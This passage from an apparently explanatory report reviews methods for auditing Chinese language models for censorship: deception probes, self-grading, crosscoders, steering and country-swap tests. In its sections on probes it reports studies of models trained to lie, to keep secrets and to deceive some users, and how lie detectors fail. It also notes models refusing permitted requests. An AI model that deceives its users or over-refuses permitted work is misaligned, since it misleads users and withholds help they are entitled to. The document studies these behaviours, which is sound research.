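One candidate is a linear probe that classifies answers as truthful or deceptive. Casademunt and colleagues trained theirs on 306 pairs of short exchanges. Both exchanges in a pair contain the same statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but one follows an instruction to give accurate information and the other an instruction to give false information. Because the statement is the same in both, the probe has to tell them apart by the instruction's effect on the activations.

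The probe is a logistic classifier, which turns an activation h into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If w · h + b is 0, the score is 0.5, and if it is 2, the score is 0.88. To set the threshold above which an answer counts as deceptive, the researchers ran the probe on 10,000 ordinary chat answers and chose the score that only 1 percent of them exceeded. The false positive rate on those answers is therefore 1 percent.

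The alternative method was to have the censored model grade its own answer. In one version, the researchers presented the answer as another model's and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the other, they asked the model whether its last reply contained anything inaccurate or biased. GPT-4.1-mini graded the same answers for comparison. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of untruthful and truthful answers that a method labels correctly, so guessing scores 50 percent.

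| Model | Method | Untruthful answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-grading, as another model's answer | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-grading, by confession | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Probe | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
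| Qwen3-VL-8B | Self-grading, as another model's answer | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Self-grading, by confession | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |

Self-grading came within about six points of the uncensored grader on the larger model and within 13 points on the smaller one. The results depend heavily on the form of the question. When asked to confess, the smaller model did so more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

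The probe's threshold did not work for political subjects in Qwen3-32B. The researchers had set it to flag 1 percent of ordinary answers, but it flagged 43 percent of truthful answers on these subjects. An auditor relying on it would accuse the model of deception for many truthful answers. The smaller model's figures look better, but its percentages are consistent with a sample of only 31 truthful answers, one of which the probe flagged.

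The probes also barely beat chance on TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions. The comparison with self-grading favours self-grading, because an answer could count as untruthful for omitting most of the facts, even if it stated nothing false. The grading question covers bias and evasion, while the probe learned only from instructions about accuracy.

That question's wording also leaves open what the model's grade was based on. The model may have compared the answer with the facts, or it may just have detected the style of a government spokesman and marked the answer as biased. An auditor could test this by rewriting true statements in an official tone and false ones in a neutral tone. If the model compares answers with facts, its grades should depend on the content rather than the tone.

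### Whose facts are they?

An American model wrote the answers behind the reference facts, another extracted the claims, and a third both checked the facts and graded the Qwen models. A critic could object that the study measures agreement with an American view of China.

In their defense, Casademunt and colleagues had a model from a second company check every fact. They also required each claim to appear at least three times, which removes one-off mistakes but not a slant that runs through all 20 answers. They told GPT-5.2 to extract only claims that China would probably censor, so a Qwen answer gets no credit for accurate information that the Chinese government would welcome.

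This matters more for some facts than for others. The Chinese government itself says that prosecutors charged Liu with inciting subversion. The list also includes the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion after police used force at a Hong Kong metro station in 2019. That claim is more a matter of interpretation. Reporting the two kinds of claim separately, with historians checking a sample, would answer much of the objection.

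The conclusion about suppressed knowledge holds either way, because even a one-sided claim had to be in the weights before unrelated training could bring it out. The objection is stronger against calling the denials false. The self-grading results give some support for calling them false, since the Chinese models rejected 81 and 95 percent of the answers that the study labelled untruthful. But those models were also trained on a web full of Western sources, so their grades are only partly independent evidence. GPT-4.1-mini's score as a grader is even less independent, because the reference facts came from its own answers.

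### Why probe results vary so widely

Other studies of falsehood probes report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC in Tam's study of partisan tweets. Here it measures how often a false answer scores higher than a truthful one. Suppose three false answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two truthful ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order. The AUROC is calculated without setting a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms in use.

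*Deception Detection in Chinese LLMs*, a student project by Zhuang, Reinthal and Fornasiere, reports an AUROC of about 0.70 for a deception probe on Qwen2.5-72B. It compares this with about 0.995 in earlier work by Apollo Research on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The two numbers come from different tests, so they don't show that Chinese models hide deception better. The 0.70 is for role-play scenarios, where Apollo's figure was 0.96. The students' own method reached only 0.79 on the same Llama model, so about two thirds of the gap on that test comes from the method rather than from Qwen.

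Using a single layer probably did not cause Zhuang and colleagues' loss of accuracy, although they suspect it did. Casademunt and colleagues reached 0.963 on Llama's role-play test using the same single layer.

On questions about China, the students' Qwen probe scored 0.454, slightly below chance, and their Llama probe scored 0.714. But this test compared answers to sensitive questions with answers to controls, whether or not the answers were true. There is no obvious reason Llama would give deceptive answers about Xinjiang, so its probe may have reacted to subjects such as torture and genocide rather than to deception. Qwen's low score is equally weak evidence that the model doesn't represent its false answers as false.

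In the earlier Llama work, Apollo reported that its probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1 percent. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73 percent.

Newer probes do much better. In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 conversations and tested them on the same 90 questions. In most of the deceptive training examples, the assistant contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the probe can learn to detect falsehoods without learning any Chinese history. After each political answer, the researchers added a question about whether it was truthful, filled in "Yes" and then "No", and took the difference between the probe's two scores. The AUROC was at least 0.98 in Kimi K3 and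 in every Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters or more. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it was 0.61 to 0.80.

The test used only answers that an AI judge had rated as almost certainly true or almost certainly false, which excluded 81 to 92 percent of each model's answers. The true answers came from between 2 and 22 questions, depending on the model. A probe could therefore score well by recognising which questions the model tends to answer truthfully. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would rule this out. Hollinsworth and colleagues publish one such pair, about Hong Kong's 2019 district elections, and the probe's scores rank the two answers correctly.

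They also measured how strongly each model leaned towards admitting that its answer was untruthful. This measure had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen3.5 models and 1.00 on Kimi K3, so the probes outperformed it on Qwen. But asking a model about its own honesty resembles the confession format, which had already done badly on a smaller Qwen model. Nobody has yet compared the new probes with the stronger format, in which the model grades the answer as if another model had written it.

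### Suppression or lying

A probe that perfectly separates true from false answers may still be detecting something that merely accompanies falsehood. In the blue-whale pairs, for example, the statement is true in both exchanges, but it follows the instruction to be accurate and violates the instruction to be false. A probe could learn to detect disobedience without learning anything about truth.

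Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes detect disobedience instead of untruthfulness. They gave Llama a sum and a formatting rule, then supplied either a right answer that broke the rule or a wrong answer that followed it. A probe with nearly the same training design as Casademunt and colleagues' had an AUROC of 0.17, so it usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. This is a particular problem for censorship, where the official-line answer is the one that complies with the model's training. However, the Qwen probes flagged most untruthful answers, so they can't have been detecting disobedience alone.

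A probe's accuracy also depends on whether the model learned its falsehoods in training or is following an instruction. Cooney and colleagues trained Qwen models to hold a secret, such as the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The models' written reasoning mentioned the secret, which is some evidence that the denials were lies. An Apollo-style probe had a median balanced accuracy of 85 percent on models instructed to lie, but only 52 percent on the trained ones. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Because censorship also comes from training, the lower figure is probably the better guide to how older probes would perform on censored models.

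Hollinsworth and colleagues later improved on this using seven models of the same kind and one of their own. Without the written reasoning, their most complex probe had a median AUROC of 0.91, but measuring how much the models leaned towards admitting the lie worked equally well.

The model the researchers built themselves promotes a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaves normally with everyone else. The probe flagged 94 percent of its denials to business customers and 2 percent of the same denials to other users. The researchers suggest that, with other users, the model takes on a character that does not have the goal of promoting the provider, and so is not lying. A censored model might likewise represent the official account as true in a Chinese conversation and as false in an English one. If so, an auditor would have to test for lying separately in each language and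 setting.

Von Klinski and colleagues partly corrected the confusion between truth and obedience by adding training examples in which the instruction calls for a wrong answer, so that the probe could no longer rely on compliance. When they put true and false answers after the same role-play instruction, the new probe's AUROC was 0.976, compared with 0.438 for the design that resembles the blue-whale pairs. They did not test it on Chinese models. A fair test on those models would use true and false answers to the same political question, written in the same tone, so that the probe could not rely on the subject or the official style.

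## Finding slants nobody has listed: comparing the features of two models

With probes and question sets, an auditor can find only the slants they think to look for. Frank chose his subjects before he computed a direction, and Casademunt and colleagues kept to subjects that outsiders already knew to be sensitive. If a model also favoured a government's position on foreign loans or fishing rights, neither test would show it.

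An auditor could instead compare the internals of two models, list what one has and the other seems to lack, and only then ask which differences are political. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this on Chinese and American models in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (February 2026).

### Splitting an activation into features

Subtracting one average activation from another requires two labelled sets of prompts, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each of the model's activations from a few features in a long list. Each feature has a direction, and the autoencoder calculates how much of that direction to add.

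*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard equations:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

Here x is the activation, f lists the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training sets W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and σ is usually a function that turns negative values into zero. The first part of the loss L penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises using many features or very strong ones, and λ sets the balance between the two parts.

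Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the list contains features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first two, at strengths 3 and 4, or the third alone, at strength 5. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. If (0.6, 0.8) represented political sensitivity, the autoencoder would have found it without anyone labelling a prompt. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

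Someone still has to work out what each feature represents. The usual method is to collect the texts on which it is strongest and have a language model describe what they have in common. This doesn't work for every feature. In the study of partisan tweets, Tam found one Republican-leaning feature that responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. Several others in the top ten were hard to interpret. At layer 18, 64 active features captured most of the partisan signal.

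### Crosscoders and reserved features

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It takes both models' activations on the same text, computes a single list of feature strengths, and rebuilds both activations from that list. Each feature therefore has two directions, dᴬ in model A and dᴮ in model B. The relative decoder norm compares their lengths:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

If a feature's direction is (3, 4) in Qwen and (0.3, 0.4) in Llama, the lengths are 5 and 0.5, and R for Qwen is 5 / (5 + 0.5), or 0.91. A value of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both models, and 1 means that it is present only in Qwen.

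Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss features that belong to one model. A feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the error for both, so training favours shared features. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's ordinary crosscoder, R for Llama averaged only 0.89 among the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama, and R for Qwen averaged 0.83 among the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen.

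Their alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides the list in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It minimises this loss:

L = Σ(‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖²) + αL_aux

Each model's rebuilt activation, x̂_A or x̂_B, can use only the shared features and those reserved for that model. The sum runs over all the training text. The last term, with α set to 0.03, makes features that have stopped responding help correct the remaining error.

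A feature reserved for Qwen has a direction of length zero in Llama, so its R for Qwen is exactly 1. The design guarantees this value even if Llama represents the same concept, so showing that a feature is specific to one model requires other evidence.

### Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Half the text came from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. The two models split text into tokens differently, so "1989" can be one token in one model and two in the other. The researchers therefore matched the shortest stretches of tokens that covered identical text and used the activation at the last token of each.

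The crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5 percent reserved for each model. Claude labelled each feature based on the ten texts that activated it most strongly, and flagged features that might relate to harmful content or behaviour. A feature counted as interpretable if Claude could use its label to tell matching texts from random ones with at least 80 percent accuracy. The table also compares a DeepSeek model with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

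| Model | Reserved features | Still active | Active and interpretable | Flagged | Reported with a clear steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6,553 | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6,553 | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,533 | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,533 | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

Jiralerspong and Bricken call the most important of Qwen's four features "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. The other three concern Taiwan, Hong Kong's political status and Chinese lending to developing countries. Llama's feature is "American exceptionalism", the belief that the United States is uniquely great among nations. Qwen also has features for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19, but steering with them had no clear effect.

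Claude's label for the CCP alignment feature describes texts about human rights, dissent and the persecution of activists and religious groups in China. A model could represent this subject without taking the party's side. The name "CCP alignment" comes from what happened when the researchers steered with the feature.

### What steering changed

Jiralerspong and Bricken scaled their steering so that a strength of 1 matched the feature's highest natural level in the training text. The table summarises some of Qwen's published replies, with the strength in brackets.

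| Question | No steering | Negative steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The significance of 4 June 1989 | Refusal | Describes largely peaceful protests, the use of the army and reports of civilian casualties (−1.5) | Says that the government aimed to maintain stability and unity (+2) |
| Hong Kong's democratic status | Official-line answer | Describes restrictions on candidates and prosecutions of critics (−0.5) | Praises the National Security Law (+1.5) |
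| The situation of the Uyghurs | Mixes the government's account with allegations of mass detention | Gives more detail on detention, surveillance and forced labour (−0.5) | Official-line answer (+1) |

Frank's ablations mostly concerned refusals, but in the Hong Kong reply, a small change to one feature turned an answer that followed the official line into a more critical and specific one.

For a broader test, the researchers asked 30 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects at 17 steering strengths from −4 to +4. Claude scored each answer from 1 to 5 for alignment with the Chinese government and for coherence. In Qwen, positive steering raised the average alignment score and negative steering lowered it, while the answers stayed coherent. Steering Llama with the corresponding direction had almost no effect. The results appear only as curves, without exact averages.

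The test of American exceptionalism used 30 questions about the United States and steering strengths from −10 to +10. Positive steering made Llama's answers steadily more boastful while keeping them coherent, but negative steering had no interpretable effect. Qwen's answers scored 20 percent, the lowest possible score, at every strength.

The alignment scale covers both refusals and answers that follow the official line. Open discussion scores 1, a smooth refusal scores 3, and an active defence of China's position scores 4. This avoids the mistake of counting only refusals, but it doesn't measure accuracy. An answer that invented an atrocity could score 1, just like a correct account. Claude also rated factual accuracy, but only for the answers about the United States.

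One published pair of replies about Taiwan shows why accuracy should be scored separately. Without steering, Qwen falsely wrote that no country recognises Taiwan as a sovereign state, but with negative steering it correctly wrote that recognition is not universal. This example has a different feature label and probably comes from another training run.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked whether the feature they had found represented propaganda in general. When they steered Qwen on controversial questions about other countries, it started writing about the Communist Party. The feature is therefore probably not a general propaganda feature, but strong steering can make the model bring up China in answers to unrelated questions.

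The narrower features had similar effects. With the Taiwan feature set to three times its natural peak, Qwen's answer to "What's on your mind?" included "I am the only legitimate government of China". Such replies show what a feature is associated with, but they are poor evidence of how the model answers ordinary users.

### The DeepSeek comparison

In the second comparison, the researchers found a CCP alignment feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Steering with it raised or lowered the model's alignment score without making the answers incoherent. The same steering had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

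Jiralerspong and Bricken present this as a replication in a separate Chinese model, but the two models are closely related. DeepSeek made the replication model by distilling R1 into a Qwen3-8B model, so the feature may come from something the two models share. A DeepSeek model with its own pretraining would be a more independent test.

The paper describes negative steering as removing the DeepSeek model's censorship, but some of the published replies support this less clearly. When asked about the effects of China's population controls, the steered model added the ageing population and the sex imbalance, but it still praised the "careful consideration" behind the policies and did not mention forced abortions or sterilisations. Its answer about the Uyghurs described discrimination and criticism of government policy, but also dwelt on terrorism and separatism.

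### How unsupervised the search was

The phrase "unsupervised discovery" in the paper's subtitle accurately describes the crosscoder's training, since nobody labeled which texts were political. However, people guided most of the later steps.

Jiralerspong and Bricken chose to compare a Chinese model with an American one, and they acknowledge that they expected ideological features because of earlier work by Rager and his colleagues on forbidden topics. They told Claude to flag "censorship or information filtering", among other things. They then decided which flagged features to report and what to call them. Finding the CCP alignment feature therefore confirmed a suspicion, and doesn't show that the method would have found a slant nobody expected.

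GPT-OSS-20B provides better evidence of discovery. One of its reserved features controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a behaviour the researchers say they did not know about beforehand. With positive steering, the model treated harmless requests as copyright problems, and in one case refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. With negative steering, it tried to supply the lyrics and passages it normally withholds, but mostly made them up. Frank's ablation of Qwen3-8B likewise removed the refusal without producing a correct answer.

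A stronger test would hide the models' names and origins from whoever sorts the features. Another would be to train a model to favour one side of an obscure dispute, then see whether an auditor who doesn't know the subject can find the bias. The flagging step could easily be the weak point, because Claude is looking for harmful features, and one for flattering descriptions of a country's railways might seem harmless.

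The web pages in the training text were in English, so a slant that appears mainly in Chinese might not get its own feature. The crosscoder also accounted for only about 82 percent of the variation in the activations, so it could miss a slant in the rest.

### False alarms and unstable features

Jiralerspong and Bricken measured errors on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. Their design recovered more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder or an earlier alternative, but it usually produced more false positives. Some of the false positives were shared concepts that the design wrongly assigned to one model, and others matched no concept.

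They argue that this trade-off is good for a safety audit because missing an important feature is worse than investigating a spurious one, and later tests can remove the spurious ones. This is reasonable for a first screening, which is how they recommend using the method, but it depends on how good the later tests are. Steering can show that a feature affects a model's answers, but a further test is needed to show that the other model has no equivalent feature.

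To measure how exclusive each feature was to one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate the feature's direction. They steered one model with the original direction and the other with the translated one, and Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so it runs from 1 for identical effects to 5 for unrelated ones. All the main political features scored 5.

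Many features with no obvious reason to be exclusive to one model also received perfect scores. A random sample of features with perfect scores included calendar calculations and software installation in Qwen, and hiking trails and winter weather in Llama. Yet Llama very likely has some way of representing leap years. A poor translation of a feature from one model to the other can also produce a high score. One Llama feature made Llama write about floating islands, but the translated version made Qwen repeat "the user is the user".

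Both models' reserved sets also contained features for violence, sexual content and hacking, which the researchers regard as likely false positives. They found no such duplication among the ideological features: no reserved Llama feature promoted the Chinese government's views, and no reserved Qwen feature promoted American exceptionalism. Their claim is only about representation. They think Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no linear counterpart in Llama, but Llama may still contain information about the party's position.

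The results also vary between training runs. The researchers trained the new design three times with 5 percent of the features reserved for each model, once with 3 percent, and once with 1 percent. They report finding the CCP alignment feature in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. The Taiwan and Hong Kong features each appeared in two runs, and the Falun Gong and COVID-19 features each appeared in only one. An auditor who trained a single crosscoder and found no Taiwan feature could conclude little from that.

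Even the count of five out of five involves some judgement. In one run, the matching label includes Taiwan, Tibet, the Dalai Lama and Tiananmen. In another, it covers authoritarian governments and political oppression in general, "particularly focusing on communist regimes". These may be the same feature with different labels, or the second feature may be much broader. Steering both on the same questions would help show which is true.

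The researchers tested only two pairs of models and make no claim about whether the features came from deliberate training or from the data. They also report that the method can work poorly for comparing a model before and after further training. This is a drawback for censorship audits, because that comparison would be the most direct way to see what post-training changed.

### A search for suppressed facts

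A feature that controls a slant is different from one that reveals a fact. Casademunt and colleagues looked for features that reveal facts and found no good evidence that sparse autoencoders help.

They trained one with about 65,000 features on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and chat. They labeled the features using other text, after removing passages that contained keywords about sensitive Chinese subjects. Otherwise a feature could have seemed to reveal a fact when its label only repeated an article about Tiananmen.

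For each question, the researchers looked at the features active where the model begins its answer, and ranked them by this score:

score = (average activation above normal) × log(1 / d)

Here d is the share of ordinary tokens on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature that averages 3 above its normal level and is active on one token in 1,000 scores 3 × 6.9, or about 21. A feature equally far above normal but active on half of all tokens scores only about 2. Features whose activity on the question is unusual therefore rank higher.

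A few features seemed informative. A question about how Falun Gong practitioners abroad organise protests activated a feature for handing out leaflets, which practitioners often do. A question about symbols used to remember 4 June 1989 activated two features related to protests. But most features only reflected the words the model was reading, and an auditor could guess even the two examples above. The researchers do not rule out better results on future models.

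This is consistent with the steering results. A slant that affects many answers recurs throughout the training text, so an autoencoder tends to learn a feature for it. A single fact, such as the name of a dissident's wife, appears so rarely that an autoencoder with 65,000 features is unlikely to learn one for it. The negative result is a reason to recover facts with other methods, such as the honesty training that worked in the same study.

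### Alibaba's own feature dictionaries

Many auditors lack the computing power to train a set of sparse autoencoders, so published ones could make this work much easier. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released 14 groups of them, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), covering every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. They have about 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time.

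The Qwen team used Qwen-Scope for development work. In one example, a model answering in English slipped into Chinese, and suppressing a Chinese-language feature stopped it. Other uses include detecting toxic text, finding redundant test questions and reducing endless repetition. The team lists auditing and comparing models before and after post-training as future directions. No published political audit appears to use Qwen-Scope.

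Qwen-Scope's main drawback for such an audit is that six of its seven models are base models, without post-training. For the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, the team used the version trained to follow instructions. The base models' features might show how a model represents Tiananmen, but may not include a feature that develops when the developer trains the model to avoid the subject. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly addresses this by providing autoencoders for the instruction-trained Qwen3 models. It uses a public collection of web text, whereas Qwen-Scope uses Alibaba's private pretraining data.

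The Qwen-Scope team left unusually large activations out of training because they would otherwise dominate the error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the team did not specify the cutoff, which is another reason outsiders can't fully reproduce the training. Jiralerspong and Bricken also had to handle large activations in Qwen, where those at the first token could be ten times the typical size, but they published their cutoff, excluding any activation more than twice the median of its batch.

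Qwen-Scope's terms of use may also discourage some auditors. They prohibit interfering with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research, and spreading harmful information that violates "socialist core values". Article 4 of China's rules for generative AI uses a similar phrase. Violators automatically lose permission to use the tools, and the project owner has the final say on what the terms mean. Academic research on censorship seems to fall within the research exception, but a company that used the features to build and sell an uncensored Qwen would be taking more of a risk.

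## Telling a state mandate from training data, company policy and safety training

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction that moves Qwen3-8B towards the Chinese government's position, but they make no claim about why the model has it. Alibaba may have trained the model to take this slant, either to comply with the law or for its own reasons, or the model may have learned it from its training data. The slant is state-mandated censorship only if a government's rules are part of the reason for it.

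An auditor can't observe that reason in a model, so the case has to rest on an argument with several parts:

1. A government rule covers the topic.
2. The model treats the topic differently from matched controls.
3. The difference appears, or becomes stronger, in post-training.
4. Neither the training data nor the language of the question explains the difference.

Together, these four premises make a state mandate likely, but they don't prove it. All four would still hold if a patriotic founder had ordered the same training without having read the rules.

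### Does a rule cover the topic?

A match between a refusal and the text of China's rules is weak evidence that the state mandated the refusal. The rules prohibit broad categories of content, such as anything that harms the nation's image, so an auditor can fit almost any critical question about China under one of them.

Chinese censorship in practice gives a more specific prediction. Political scientists have found that censors on Chinese social media tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could help people organise. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make the same distinction. They asked models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Some requests involved only expressing an opinion and others involved mobilising people, and both kinds included support for the government and opposition to it.

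Chinese models more often refused requests to help mobilise people, even for peaceful activities that supported the government. A company that only wanted to avoid offending the party would have little reason to refuse help with a pro-party rally. But general caution about political campaigns could produce the same pattern, so interpreting the result requires a comparison between countries.

The models also refused some requests for criticism that involved no organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company risks more by leaving prohibited content available than by removing too much. If so, some of these refusals go beyond what the rules require, but companies still have an incentive under those rules to allow them.

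Other answers follow the official line on subjects that the rules don't obviously cover. CEIAS asked Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order. The answer soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and "a community with a shared future for mankind", a Xi Jinping slogan. Nothing in the *Interim Measures* requires an official line on Australian foreign policy. The answer may be a side effect of training meant for questions about China, in which case the rules caused it indirectly.

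### Changing only the country

To test whether models treat China differently, Liu and colleagues wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics. They set each one in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. For instance, one request named Beijing and Shanghai in one version, Washington and Atlanta in another, and the invented cities of Kingsport and Fairhaven in a third.

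Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China than the foreign or fictional versions. Refusal rates for those two were statistically equivalent, so the models weren't just reacting to a place name. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected more often instead of refusing outright, which a count of refusals would miss.

On a separate set of harmful requests, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for others. This comparison is much better evidence than overall refusal rates, but it includes only four models from each country. There are 70 ways to assign the labels "Chinese" and "American" to these models, and 17 of them give a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini changes the estimate to −0.9 points.

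Swapping city names doesn't work for questions about history, because the events of June 1989 have no exact counterpart in Atlanta. Frank therefore paired different events, such as the repression in Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent, and Tibet with Western Sahara. The events in a pair differ in scale, in date and in how openly people have debated them. He confirmed that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 English prompts neutrally, so nothing in the wording forces a refusal. He also reports that for 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China and answered the other. This criterion is easy to meet, since he drew on results from 20 models, many of them Chinese.

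Controls should also match the test prompts in tone. Frank attributes Phi-4-mini's refusals to sharp wording, and therefore to ordinary safety training rather than political censorship. His data can't establish this, because the model refused none of the English prompts and he never asked it a neutral question in Chinese. The paper also doesn't describe any Chinese versions of the controls. A fair test would give each model prompts at all four levels of sharpness, along with controls, in both English and Chinese.

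Company policy can also produce differences between countries. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* on tests by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Testers in Australia asked ten commercial models, nearly all from American companies, to write political criticism. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of requests about five freer ones.

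Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. One refusal described criticising government leaders as something that could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. The model also refused every request for a flyer about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, so its refusals weren't specific to China.

Liu and colleagues' foreign setting was a democracy, so their experiment doesn't rule out this kind of caution in Chinese models. A model that refuses more requests about any country with strict speech laws would also refuse more requests about Beijing than about Washington. Adding versions set in Riyadh and Bangkok would help separate the two explanations.

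Matched controls can also hide censorship. CEIAS found that whether Kimi and DeepSeek switched to official messaging depended on the topic and hardly at all on the country. If a model repeats party slogans when asked about human rights in either China or Estonia, it will use official messaging at similar rates for both countries, and an auditor who only compares the rates will miss the censorship. The slogans are better evidence in that case, because few other sources would describe Estonia in those terms.

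### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and post-trained versions of seven open-weight models. They described disputes between two countries and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably. In one dispute, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace and the defenders shoot it down. Each country played both roles and appeared as both the first and the second option, so a model that only favoured defenders or the first option wouldn't score as biased.

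They measured the model's lean towards China in log-odds:

lean = log P(China) − log P(other country)

A score of 0 means that the model is equally likely to choose either country. A score of +2.91 means that it is e^2.91, or about 18, times as likely to choose China as the other country. The table gives the results in English for the four Chinese models.

| Model | Developer | Base version | Post-trained version |
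|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The models from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral all moved against China in post-training, by 0.72 to 2.04, though no law required it. Post-training can evidently make a model favour its developer's part of the world without a mandate, perhaps through the example answers or the people who rate the replies. Qwen's large change also came after pretraining, and could have happened the same way at Alibaba.

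The pattern of Qwen's lean isn't clear evidence of a rule either. The lean was about as strong in disputes about borders and trade (average 3.09) as in those about sovereignty, internal affairs and other politically charged subjects (3.10). Rules aimed at particular subjects would more likely concentrate the lean there. The scenarios also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where state censorship should be strongest.

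The size of the lean depends on the format. When Qwen had to explain its reasoning before choosing, the score fell from +2.91 to +0.84 (odds of about 2.3 to 1), and its choices split almost evenly. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have a preference that a forced choice doesn't reveal.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, researchers trained Qwen2.5's base model to reproduce the post-trained version's activations on harmless prompts. The two versions' activations then differed most on prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects. After the same procedure, a pair of Llama-2 models differed less on those subjects than on the average harmless prompt.

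The comparison with Llama-2 makes it more likely that the difference is specific to Qwen's post-training. But it doesn't show how the answers changed, since teaching a model more facts about Tiananmen would also alter its activations. The paper doesn't say that Alibaba made the change deliberately, because comparing two versions can't distinguish an intended change from a side effect.

For Qwen3.5, Herm-an likewise relies on the base version being able to answer questions that the finished model censors. But a base model may already tend to refuse some questions, because recent web text contains many chatbot replies, including refusals. Post-training could then strengthen that tendency. To measure this, an auditor should put the same questions to both versions in the same format and count refusals and official-line answers separately.

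Finding the same gaps in a model before and after post-training wouldn't rule out a state mandate. Chinese standards also require companies to filter their training data, so a mandate can cause gaps before post-training begins.

### State media and censored text

A model can also learn a government's view from ordinary web text. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for material from Chinese state-coordinated media (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Nature, July 2026). They compared five-word sequences in each document with those in state-scripted articles and articles from a party study app. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 percent. That is roughly 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up to 24 percent matched.

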